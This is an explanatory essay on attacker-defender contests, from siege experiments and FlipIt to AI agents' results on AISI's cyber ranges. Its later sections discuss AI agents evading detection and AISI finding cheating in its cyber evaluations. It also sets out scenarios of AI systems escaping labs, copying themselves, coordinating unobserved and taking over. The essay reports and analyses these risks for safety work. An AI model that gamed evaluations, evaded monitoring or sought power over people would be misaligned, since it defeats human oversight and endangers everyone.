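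2. Winning the second battle only earns the defender the right to fight the third, which is worth 100. The stakes are therefore 100 and 50, and the defender wins 75% of the time and gains 50 on average.
3. Winning the first battle is worth 50 to the defender, the same as to the attacker. Each wins half the time, and the defender gains nothing on average.

The defender survives the whole siege with a probability of 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.83, or 31%. Each battle lowers the defender's expected gain by 50. If a fourth battle comes before these three, winning it earns only the right to fight a siege worth nothing on average, so the defender should surrender at once. In the example with three sites, the defender surrenders only at random, because outspending a careless attacker once could secure the whole prize. Here the surrender is certain, because an easy win in one battle only leads to more fighting.

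In an endless siege the defender should also give up immediately, which is a bleak version of the defender's dilemma. Deck and Sheremeta asked why real attackers do not then attack more often. They answered that attackers have limited resources, other possible targets and expenses that don't help them win, all of which reduce the value of a victory. If a victory were worth 5 to the attacker instead of 50, the same defender would be willing to fight up to 30 battles.

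In a test of the model, 96 students at Chapman University each played one of three versions 20 times. The attacker's prize was always 50.

| Version | Defender wins: predicted | Defender wins: actual | Defender's average gain: predicted | Defender's average gain: actual | Attacker's average gain: predicted | Attacker's average gain: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 battles, defender's prize 150 | 31% | 41% | 0 | −6.7 | 0 | −6.0 |
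| 3 battles, defender's prize 100 | 0% | 29% | 0 | −7.5 | 50 | 11.6 |
| 4 battles, defender's prize 150 | 0% | 27% | 0 | −17.4 | 50 | 3.2 |

As predicted, defenders won less often when they had more battles to fight or less to gain. But where the theory predicted that they would give up and spend nothing, they did so less than 5% of the time. Their resistance cost them money, but it also eliminated most of the attackers' expected gain.

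The students also divided their effort differently from the predictions. In the version with three battles and a prize of 150, defenders should have spent 25 on average in every battle, but they spent 27 in the first, 33 in the second and 39 in the third. Attackers' spending should have fallen steadily from 25 to 8, but they spent 18, 13 and 17. In nearly half the contests that reached a third battle, the attacker spent at least ten times as much on one battle as on any other. The students did not move closer to the predictions with practice.

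Deck and Sheremeta suggest that people may keep fighting because of what they have already spent, or because they enjoy winning. Enjoyment would explain why defenders refused to surrender, but not why attackers concentrated their effort in one battle. The students also started with $20 from the experimenters and could not lose their own money, which may have made them more willing to fight than people with more at risk.

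### Detection and unknown aims

None of these models includes detection. An attacker who fails loses only the effort, and a defender who wins a battle in the siege learns nothing that helps prevent the next one. Real defenders may identify an attacker after the first failed attack. In the siege with four battles and a prize of 150, the defender should surrender. But if repelling the first attack always led to the attacker's arrest, only one battle would matter, and the defender would win it 83% of the time.

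The models with several sites also assume that effort at one site does nothing for the others. That is true of guards at a door but not of a security team that monitors every site at once, so a defender who invests in detection may not have to divide the whole budget.

Both sides in the models also know what the other wants. A defender with three sites and a prize of 300 should always fight an attacker whose prize is 100, but should sometimes give up against one whose prize is 200. Real defenders seldom know which of these attackers they face. Hausken cites work by Vicki Bier and colleagues on how to divide a defence when the attacker's goals are uncertain, but his own model leaves out this uncertainty.

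Attackers can misjudge defenders too. In the siege with four battles, an attacker who trusted the theory would have bid almost nothing in the first battle and expected the defender to surrender, but the average defender spent 18.

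## Whether one loss ends the contest

In the game of siege, the defender loses the game by losing a single battle. Many real defenders can lose a round and carry on, so they do not have to win every time. The severity of the defender's dilemma therefore depends on the consequences of a single loss.

### Recoverable and irrecoverable losses

A loss is recoverable if the defender can play another round after it, and irrecoverable otherwise. Whether a loss is recoverable depends on what the defender was protecting.

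Suppose ransomware encrypts every computer in a hospital. If the hospital has a recent backup that the attackers could not reach, its staff can wipe the machines, restore the data and fix the weakness that let the attackers in. The hospital loses several days of work, and some patients may suffer lasting harm, but it can defend the same network again the next week.

Now suppose a thief copies the hospital's patient records. A backup doesn't help, because the hospital still has the records. It can change any passwords in the database, but it cannot make the diagnoses secret again. This one loss ends the contest over the secrecy of those records, although the hospital can still protect the records of future patients.

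The death of a state's leader is final for the leader, but usually not for the state, because a successor can take office.

### What the IRA would have won at Brighton

The IRA was right that it needed luck only once to kill Thatcher, but her death alone would not have achieved its aim of making Britain leave Northern Ireland. The Conservatives would have chosen a new leader, who would have commanded the same army and police. Killing most of the cabinet would have caused more disruption, but Parliament could still have supported a new government.

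The IRA's successful attacks support this. On one day in 1979 it killed 18 soldiers and Lord Mountbatten, a relative of the Queen, but Britain stayed in Northern Ireland. The Brighton bomb killed a member of Parliament, but the party conference resumed that morning. The government also continued its talks with Ireland, though Thatcher slowed them to avoid seeming to give in. The 1985 agreement that followed gave the Irish government an advisory role in Northern Ireland but did not change who governed it.

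Thatcher's death might still have mattered a great deal, because her successor could have been more willing to withdraw from Northern Ireland, or harsher. One success would have given the IRA a chance of changing British policy, but no guarantee.

An assassination can also lead to a much larger loss. In *Nuclear War*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman cites the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, which caused a general war in Europe even though the chance of that was small. Austria-Hungary could replace the heir to its throne, but the empire did not survive the war.

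### Survival when one loss is final

If one loss does end the contest, the defender has to win every round. It does not follow that the defender will eventually lose. Let p₁ be the chance of losing the first round, p₂ the chance of losing the second after surviving the first, and so on. The chance of surviving n rounds is:

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of surviving 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. After 1,000 years it is about one in 23,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to 2%, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 98%.

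As long as no single round is certain to be lost, the defender has some chance of surviving for ever if the risks add up to a finite total, and none if they do not:

1. The chance of losing at some point is never more than the sum of the risks. If the total is finite, there must be a round after which the remaining risks add up to less than 50%. The defender has some chance of reaching that round, and then a better than even chance of never losing.
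2. The chance of surviving is never more than e^(−total), because 1 − p is never more than e^(−p). If the total grows without limit, this falls to zero.

Here are some examples, all starting with a risk of 1% in the first year:

| How the yearly risk changes | Total of all the risks | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | No limit | 37% | 0% |
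| Falls by 1% of its value each year | 100% | 53% | 37% |
| Falls by 20% of its value each year | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Halves each year | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33% …) | No limit | 95% | 0% |

The last row shows that a defender can still be certain to lose eventually if the risk falls too slowly. But in that case it would take more than 10^29 years for the chance of survival to drop to a half. We may therefore learn little about any period that matters by proving that a defender must eventually lose.

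People have long argued about nuclear war in these terms. Hellman compares deterrence to Russian roulette. A player who pulls the trigger once a day on a revolver with 600 chambers and one bullet has only about a 5% chance of dying in the first month, but will die eventually. In *Rethinking National Security*, Hellman assumes for illustration that the risk of a third world war is one in 500 each year, which gives a child born today a nearly one in six chance of seeing one in a lifetime of about 80 years.

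The political scientist Joseph Nye objected to such reasoning in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow had claimed in 1960 that nuclear war within ten years was "a mathematical certainty". Nye replied that the risks in different years are not independent. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Nye argued that the risk was lower in 1963 because it had been so high the year before.

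That is a good objection to multiplying the same risk year after year, but dependence between years does not guarantee safety. Leaders may become careful after a crisis and careless again once they forget it. The total risk stays limited only if the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough. Nye cites a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, that gives a total risk of about 5% for all time, as in the 20% row of the table. Nye also repeats the abolitionists' point that halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero. This is true, but the table shows that the yearly risk does not have to reach zero for the total to stay limited.

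Whether the risk can keep falling is a harder question. Hellman thinks that even destroying every nuclear weapon would not be enough, because people would still know how to build them. If that knowledge keeps the risk from falling below 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving a century is at most about 99%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is at most about 37%. Hellman concludes that people must give up the "mentality of war" itself.

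*Survivorship curves and existential risk* points out that reducing risk early helps more than reducing it by the same amount later. If the risk is 1% a year, halving it now raises the chance of surviving 100 years from 37% to 61%. A defender who waits 50 years would have to eliminate the risk completely to do as well.

The value of winning one round also depends on the rounds that follow. If the risk is 1% a year for ever, removing this year's risk adds only one year to the average survival time. If the danger ends after this year, removing this year's risk secures the whole future. For this reason, Thorstad argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that high estimates of the risk to humanity tend to weaken the case for reducing it. The case is stronger if humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will give way to a much safer one.

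### FlipIt, a contest without a final loss

Repeated attacks look very different if each side can take back what it has lost. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, modelled this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The team, which included the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, had in mind intruders who secretly take over a computer system and stay there. The rules are simple:

- Each player has a button and can press it at any time. Pressing it gives that player control of a resource, such as a password or a server.
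- Each press, or move, has a cost.
- Neither player sees the other's moves. In the basic game, a player can find out who has control only by moving.
- The game has no end. A player's score is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving.

Suppose a company resets a password every 10 days and an attacker steals it every 20 days, and neither knows the other's timing. A theft then occurs in half of the periods between resets, and the stolen password works for an average of five days before the next reset. The company loses about 18 rounds a year, but the attacker has a working password only a quarter of the time.

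Van Dijk and colleagues worked out how often each side should move if both do so at regular intervals from a random starting point. They measured costs in time, so a cost of four days means that a move is worthwhile only if it brings at least four days of control. If a move costs the defender one day, the equilibrium is as follows:

| Cost of an attacker's move | Defender moves every | Attacker moves every | Attacker's share of control | Defender's score | Attacker's score |
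|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 4 days | 2 days | 75% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 day | 2 days | 2 days | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 days | 4 days | 8 days | 25% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 days | 8 days | 32 days | 12.5% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 10 days | 20 days | 200 days | 5% | 0.9 | 0 |

The side with the higher cost gains nothing overall. Each side's share of control and its score depend only on the ratio of the two costs, so halving the cost of a password reset helps the company as much as doubling the cost of a theft.

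A defender who announces a schedule in advance can do even better. Suppose a theft is worthwhile only if the attacker then holds the password for more than four days on average, and the company commits to resetting it slightly more often than every eight days. An attacker who does not know the exact days would hold the password for less than four days on average after each theft, and so gives up. The company's score rises from 0.75 to almost 0.875.

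Acting at fixed intervals is a mistake for a defender whose attacker can see when each action happens. An attacker can keep trying a stolen password until it stops working, then steal the new one immediately. If the company resets the password every ten days, the attacker can have a working one almost all the time. The company would have to reset it more than once every four days to make the thefts unprofitable.

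The defender can instead reset it at random, with the same chance of a reset in every hour. The attacker then cannot use the time of the last reset to predict the next. If resets come every four days on average, the attacker again does best to give up. When a move costs both sides the same, the defender cannot profitably drive the attacker out, but still scores 0.13 by moving at random, against 0.54 for the attacker. In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues, adding a fixed wait before each random interval raised the defender's score by 15% to 140%.

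They did not solve the game in which both sides adapt to what they learn. *QFlip (2019)* studies adaptive play using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its moves by trial and error.

FlipIt is suited to modelling an attacker who wants lasting control. Van Dijk and colleagues distinguish this from a "one-time mission", where the score can be misleading. If each theft takes four days off the attacker's score, the defender in the table is in control 87.5% of the time but loses control about 11 times a year. An attacker who needs an hour to copy a database could do so on any of those occasions.

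### Recovery as a defence

A defender can prepare for losses as well as try to prevent them. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of destroying a company's data, and the company would not survive without that data. Backups do not stop attacks, but if they fail in only one out of 20 successful attacks, the risk of permanently losing the data drops to 0.05% a year. The company's chance of surviving 100 years then rises from 37% to 95%.

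Restoring data from backups works only if the attacker cannot destroy the backups. In one of Mandiant's cases, the intruders did destroy them. If half of all successful attackers can reach the backups, the company's chance of surviving 100 years is only 61%. The company must also remove the intruder before it restores the data. Van Dijk and colleagues give the example of an intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw. Reinstalling the software will remove this intruder, but installing the available patches will not.

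Recovery is also more useful when it is easy. Many companies run virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical machine. Staff can rebuild these from a clean copy far more easily than they can reinstall the software on a physical computer. In FlipIt, easier rebuilding lowers the cost of the defender's moves. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to rebuilding virtual machines, resetting passwords and regularly replacing encryption keys.

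Isolating systems from one another limits the loss from a single successful attack. Suppose a company divides a million customer records equally among ten separate databases, each with a 1% yearly chance of a breach. The chance that a thief gets into at least one is 9.6%, compared with 1% for a single database. The average number of records stolen stays the same, but each breach exposes only 100,000 customers, and losing all the records is extremely unlikely unless a shared failure opens all ten databases.

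*BG-FlipIn (2025)* notes that players in basic FlipIt cannot control part of the resource, so the game does not model isolation. *FlipThem* extends the game to several resources, and the attacker may need to control more than one of them. If an attacker must control two servers at once, and holds each one 12.5% of the time independently of the other, it holds both only 1.6% of the time.

Defenders can limit the damage from stolen secrets in a similar way. Suppose a company replaces its encryption key every month and a spy steals the key for June. Van Dijk and colleagues describe "forward-secure" methods, which protect messages from May and earlier but not those from July onwards. Other methods protect both, but require a second party to help with each new key. None of these methods can make the June messages secret again once the spy has read them.

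Some losses are largely irreversible. Even if the British Army secured its computer the day after Anderson's Paddy copied the list of informers, the IRA would still know the names. If the army noticed the theft in time, it could move to safety any informers the IRA had not already killed.

Recovery also requires someone able to carry it out. A state can replace a prime minister because its other institutions survive. Nye points out that a nuclear war might stay limited and lead the survivors to make a larger one less likely. After an all-out nuclear war, or a permanent loss of human control to AI systems, there might be nobody left with the power to rebuild. Backups and isolation help against such losses only if they keep some part of the defender out of the attacker's reach.

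## How AI agents perform on attacks with many stages

In April 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, held a contest between AI teams and 403 human teams, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). The AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges, which took one step each, and did about as well as the human teams. The human teams did far better on the final challenges, which took several steps.

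That result fits the attacker's dilemma, since an agent that passes each stage 95% of the time completes 32 stages in a row only 19% of the time. But agents have improved quickly since then, and by December 2026 two AI models could complete a long attack on a well-protected test network almost every time.

### The half-life model

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple rule for how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used data from METR, a research organisation that had tested AI agents on 170 tasks in areas such as programming and cybersecurity and estimated how long each takes a human. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, this was 59 minutes.

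Ord's rule is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, counted in the minutes a human would need. Its success then falls exponentially with length, as a radioactive sample decays, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. If L is the length of the task and h is the half-life:

chance of success = 0.5^(L/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 0.1% of ten-hour tasks. Each hour of work acts as a stage that the agent has a 50% chance of passing, so its chance of completing a ten-hour task is the same as its chance of passing ten such stages in a row.

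Measuring a task's length in working time avoids the problem with Mueller's 20 obstacles to a nuclear plot, where the result depended on how finely he divided the plot. In Ord's model, six 10-minute tasks in a row are as hard as one 60-minute task.

The model also shows how quickly a long chain stops protecting a target as agents improve. Each time the half-life doubles, the chance of completing a given operation becomes the square root of what it was. For an operation that takes a human ten hours, the chances are:

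| Agent's half-life | Chance of completing the operation |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1% |
| 2 hours | 3% |
| 4 hours | 18% |
| 8 hours | 42% |
| 16 hours | 65% |

METR found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the four doublings in the table would take about 28 months. A defender who makes the operation twice as long cancels one doubling and so gains about seven months.

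### Whether the failure rate stays constant

Ord's model predicts that an agent can complete 80% of tasks that are about a third as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that would be 19 minutes. METR measured 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The gap was wider across AI models. METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so agents failed on short tasks more often than Ord's model predicts.

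People's results also departed from a constant failure rate. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes.

He later changed his mind about agents too. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that their failure rate probably falls during a task, so they do worse than his model predicts on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon and better on longer ones. The analyses behind this view add one number, κ, to the formula:

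chance of success = 0.5^((L/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's original rule, and if κ is lower, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The difference is largest for long operations:

| Length of task | Success if κ = 1 | Success if κ = 0.9 | Success if κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
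| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 92% | 84% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 27% | 35% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 0.4% | 6% |

If an attacker tries an operation of the last kind 50 times, the chance of at least one success is about 5% when κ is 1 and 96% when κ is 0.6.

Zhao objects that the same curve can appear even if the failure rate never falls during any task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It completes 72% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same half-life, it would complete only 4% of ten-hour tasks, but it completes 25%, nearly all of them from the easier half. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

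Which explanation is right matters to a defender. If agents become more reliable as an attack proceeds, adding stages to the end of a chain helps little. If some tasks are just harder than others, a network of the harder kind still gets the full benefit of its length, and the ten-hour attack on it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts.

Running the same task twice helps distinguish the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as a two-hour task once. If the rate falls during a task, the agent is less likely to complete the one-hour task twice, because it must get through the risky early part twice. This comparison works even when some tasks are harder than others, provided long tasks are not harder per minute than short ones.

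Zhao applied the test to METR's published runs. In the first dataset, the five leading models succeeded twice at the same task more often than a falling or even a constant failure rate would allow. In a newer dataset, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao does not conclude that agents become less reliable the longer they work, since the pattern could also appear if human working time is a poor measure of difficulty. The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that lasts another hour, and METR never gave agents the same task at two lengths.

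*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to such an experiment, with 10,664 runs on computer-generated tasks of varying length. A constant chance of failure per step gave the best fit for 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success dropped sharply at some point, and strong models were nearly perfect before that point.

These tasks were not cyberattacks, but both patterns matter for defence. Ord's original rule is still a reasonable first estimate when the tasks are similar. But where the success rate drops sharply at a certain length, extra stages barely reduce an agent's chance of success until the chain reaches that length, and a better model may get through the whole chain.

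### The Last Ones, a 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured how well agents carry out whole attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built to test attack or defence. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. AISI divided the attack on it into 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking full control of it.

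AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each had a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. The best single run reached 22 steps, but no model finished the attack.

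Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with the same budget of up to 100 million tokens. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May 2026 a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in six out of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three out of ten.

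The formula for passing every stage, p^k, with k = 32, turns these completion rates into an average reliability per step:

- Three completions in ten imply p = 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3%.
- Six completions in ten imply p = 0.6^(1/32), or about 98.4%.

The implied chance of failing at a step thus dropped from 3.7% to 1.6%, which doubled the completion rate. To complete nine attempts in ten, a model would need a 99.7% success rate at each step.

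An attacker does not need that much reliability. If an agent completes the attack three times in ten, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A chain of 32 steps demands more effort from such an attacker but rarely prevents the attack.

The figures per step are only a summary, because some steps are harder than others. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack, including six hours for the 22 steps completed in the best run of its first study. On average, an expert would therefore need about 16 minutes for each of those steps and about 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten. AISI later raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.

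The results for Mythos Preview also suggest that the hardest steps come late. If it had a 96.3% chance of completing each step and any failure ended the attempt, its seven unfinished attempts should have stopped after about 12 steps on average, but they reached about 18.

Ord's rule gives another summary of the same results, based on working time instead of steps. If the attack takes an expert 14 hours, three completions in ten correspond to a half-life of eight hours, and six in ten to 19 hours. If it takes an expert 20 hours, the half-lives are 11.5 and 27 hours. On either estimate, the half-life more than doubled between the two versions, but with only ten attempts each, chance could account for much of that difference.

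AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, shows that the number of steps alone is a poor guide to difficulty. It simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has only seven steps, but the later version of Mythos Preview completed it in three out of ten attempts. That implies 84% reliability per step, compared with 98.4% for the same model on The Last Ones.

Retries are another reason to treat the figures as a summary, because a model on The Last Ones can retry a failed step until its token budget runs out. The 96.3% is therefore the average chance of eventually getting past a step, and it depends on the size of that budget. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens let models complete up to 59% more steps, and AISI saw no sign that the benefit was levelling off.

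The range also made retrying easy. AISI explained in July 2026 that its ranges at that time had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The designers had also placed the weaknesses the model needed and started it inside the network. In the same month, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may not reflect the skills AISI meant to test.

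### Zero Energy, a hardened network

AISI then built a range, Zero Energy, that removed some of these advantages. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its designers did not plant a route to the goal. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The network has separate sections for ordinary business, administration and research. It also has a single sign-on system, a dedicated computer for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated software that protects each machine.

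The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. They had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section, and AISI told them nothing about how to do it. AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

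On 1 December 2026 it announced that two had done so, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). Both are OpenAI models. The number of runs comes from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the median times from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*:

| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
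|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault ended another run by GPT-6 Astra early. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but this does not prove that it always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would also do this about once in 20 times. Even a 78% success rate would be far higher than any model had achieved on The Last Ones, and Zero Energy is the harder range. AISI planned no route through the network, so there is no fixed number of steps from which to calculate the model's reliability per step.

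A misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI described this as "assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker is already inside. The result therefore shows what the models could do after entry, not how often they would have got in. If they could have broken in only half the time, for instance, they would have completed about half as many full attacks.

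Nobody was defending the network, which is the most important omission for the attacker's dilemma. Software on each machine could block an action, but no person or AI system investigated the alerts or tried to remove the intruder. The models could therefore retry a failed step as often as their time and budget allowed, and only a stage they could not pass at all would have stopped them.

This may explain why the results jumped from no successes to success in every completed run. If there was even one necessary stage that GPT-5.6 Sol could not pass, more attempts would not have helped. A newer model that could pass every stage with enough tries could succeed in every run. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

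Other conditions made the test easier than some real attacks. AISI disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results do not apply to the versions that OpenAI offers to the public. The network lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI switched off one Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation.

It is less clear whether the network itself was easier to attack than a typical company's. It was small and had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, forgotten systems that most companies have. A real company's cloud provider may protect it somewhat, but its users and old systems give an attacker more ways in. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive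 Capabilities*.

### Whether agents can avoid detection

How much a long chain protects a target depends on how many failed steps the defender catches in time. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each try at each of 32 stages always finishes if nobody catches its failures, but finishes only 18% of the time if the defender catches half of them, and 3% if the defender catches them all. AISI's ranges are close to the first case, so their results are little evidence of how agents would perform in the other two.

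There is some evidence that agents have improved less at avoiding detection than at the rest of an attack. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate tasks in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
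| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

On AISI's range, GPT-6 Astra solved a network that the older model never solved. The two models were practically equal on Irregular's evasion tasks. This suggests that GPT-6 Astra's advantage on Zero Energy came from being better at getting through the stages, which is the ability that a range without defenders tests.

The 52% is an average score on a set of tasks, so it does not mean a real defender would miss 52% of an agent's steps. An operation may need to avoid detection many times, and the defender's equipment and staff affect the odds each time. The scores also do not measure how well the agents would do if their developers trained them specifically for stealth.

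Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra against fully hardened targets, but the same model defeated a network that AISI describes as hardened. These results do not necessarily conflict, because testers use "hardened" for different sets of defences. Neither result supports a general claim that AI agents can or cannot break into a well-protected organisation.

Speed may partly make up for poor stealth. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of about 15 hours on Zero Energy, while the median dwell time in Mandiant's cases was 14 days, so an agent at that pace would often finish long before anyone noticed it. But the agents in the test had no reason to be careful, and avoiding alerts would probably take them more time or force them to give up some of the attempts that made them successful.

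In April 2026 AISI announced plans for ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy added automated protection but not real-time incident response. AISI has said the next version will separate parts of the network more strongly and test models from both outside and inside. Starting from outside would restore the stages that the router error removed.

Haigh similarly said that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, the staff who monitor a network and respond to intrusions. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks without human help, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly finds. Many of those networks have no such team.

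## The argument that humans must win every round against AI

The models in AISI's tests attacked a network because AISI told them to. Some researchers fear that a future AI system might try to take power from people without any such instruction. They apply the defender's dilemma to that contest, with humanity as the defender:

1. At some point an AI system, or a set of them, will be able to take over the world if it tries.
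2. Humans cannot undo a takeover.
3. Each powerful system, each copy of it and each successor will be a new occasion for a takeover.
4. Humans therefore have to be safe on every occasion.

Yudkowsky, who named the multiple stage fallacy, made the best-known version of this argument in 2022. He wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. Alignment means giving an AI system aims that do not lead it to act against people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes the passage in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). One of Yudkowsky's examples is a system that gets onto the internet without permission and builds something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. He accepts that people can learn a lot from weaker systems. He thinks they would find a solution within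 a century if they had unlimited retries, but nobody would be left to retry after a fatal error.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expanded the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's thesis, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that everyone will die if anyone uses "anything remotely like current techniques" to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

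Yudkowsky mainly worries that one particular round is very hard to win. The four-step argument adds that there are many rounds, so small risks accumulate. This addition matters little to someone who puts the risk in the first round at 90%, but for someone who puts it at 1%, most of the danger may come from later rounds, and the number of rounds matters a great deal.

A householder can stop a burglar who tries to break in, but an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would succeed if it tried to take over. Humans would therefore win a round only if the AI did not try. Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the first time AI systems gain such an advantage, because from then on human safety depends on the systems' choices rather than on their inability to take over.

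### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of advantage, which differ in how many AI agents have to act before humans lose:

| Kind of advantage | Who could take over | What has to happen before humans lose |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent, without help from other AIs | That agent tries |
| Coordination | A set of agents that are able to work together | All of them try, and they coordinate |
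| Short-term correlation | A set of agents that act separately within a short period | All of them seek power in that period |
| Long-term correlation | A set of agents that act separately over a long period | All of them seek power at some time in that period |

Most stories about AI takeover involve a unilateral advantage. Carlsmith does not think such an advantage is inevitable, and argues that people should try to prevent any single system from ever having one. They could do this by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to each system, with power widely spread and defences that keep improving. This would be much harder if one system could quickly gain power by copying or improving itself, or if it started far ahead of the others.

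A coordination advantage is harder to prevent, because the obvious protection against one powerful AI is another powerful AI. A company may need a superintelligent program to defend its network against a superintelligent hacker, and a country may need an AI-run army to resist somebody else's. If at some point only agents B, C and D can restrain agent A, and all four work together, nothing might be left to restrain them.

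Carlsmith thinks people will probably come to depend on AI agents in this way if development continues unabated, but he mentions some alternatives. Part of the protection could come from AI tools that do not pursue goals, from technology whose workings people can verify, or from humans themselves. The agents might also be unable to coordinate, for example if they could not communicate unobserved. He thinks preventing coordination could be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but doubts it would work against much more capable ones.

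Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that several superintelligences could keep one another in check. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, they object that people would get only one chance to find out whether the arrangement worked. They add that nobody knows how to make any of the AIs care about people.

AI agents that cannot communicate could still have a short-term correlation advantage, because events could lead them to coordinate without planning to. A war, a natural disaster or one agent's visible attempt to seize power could make such an attempt more promising for many agents at once. After seeing one agent try, others might join in because they expect a share of the gains, or because they fear that people will tighten controls on all AIs if the attempt fails.

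The length of the period matters because people can use it to respond. Suppose one agent escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto computers in one country, and an unrelated agent does the same elsewhere. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins, but if they are only a few days apart, people may have to handle both together. A long-term correlation advantage is therefore easier to prevent than a short-term one. But if people responded too slowly to prevent it, it would be more dangerous, because the agents would not need to act at nearly the same time.

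### Whether an attempt would succeed and be final

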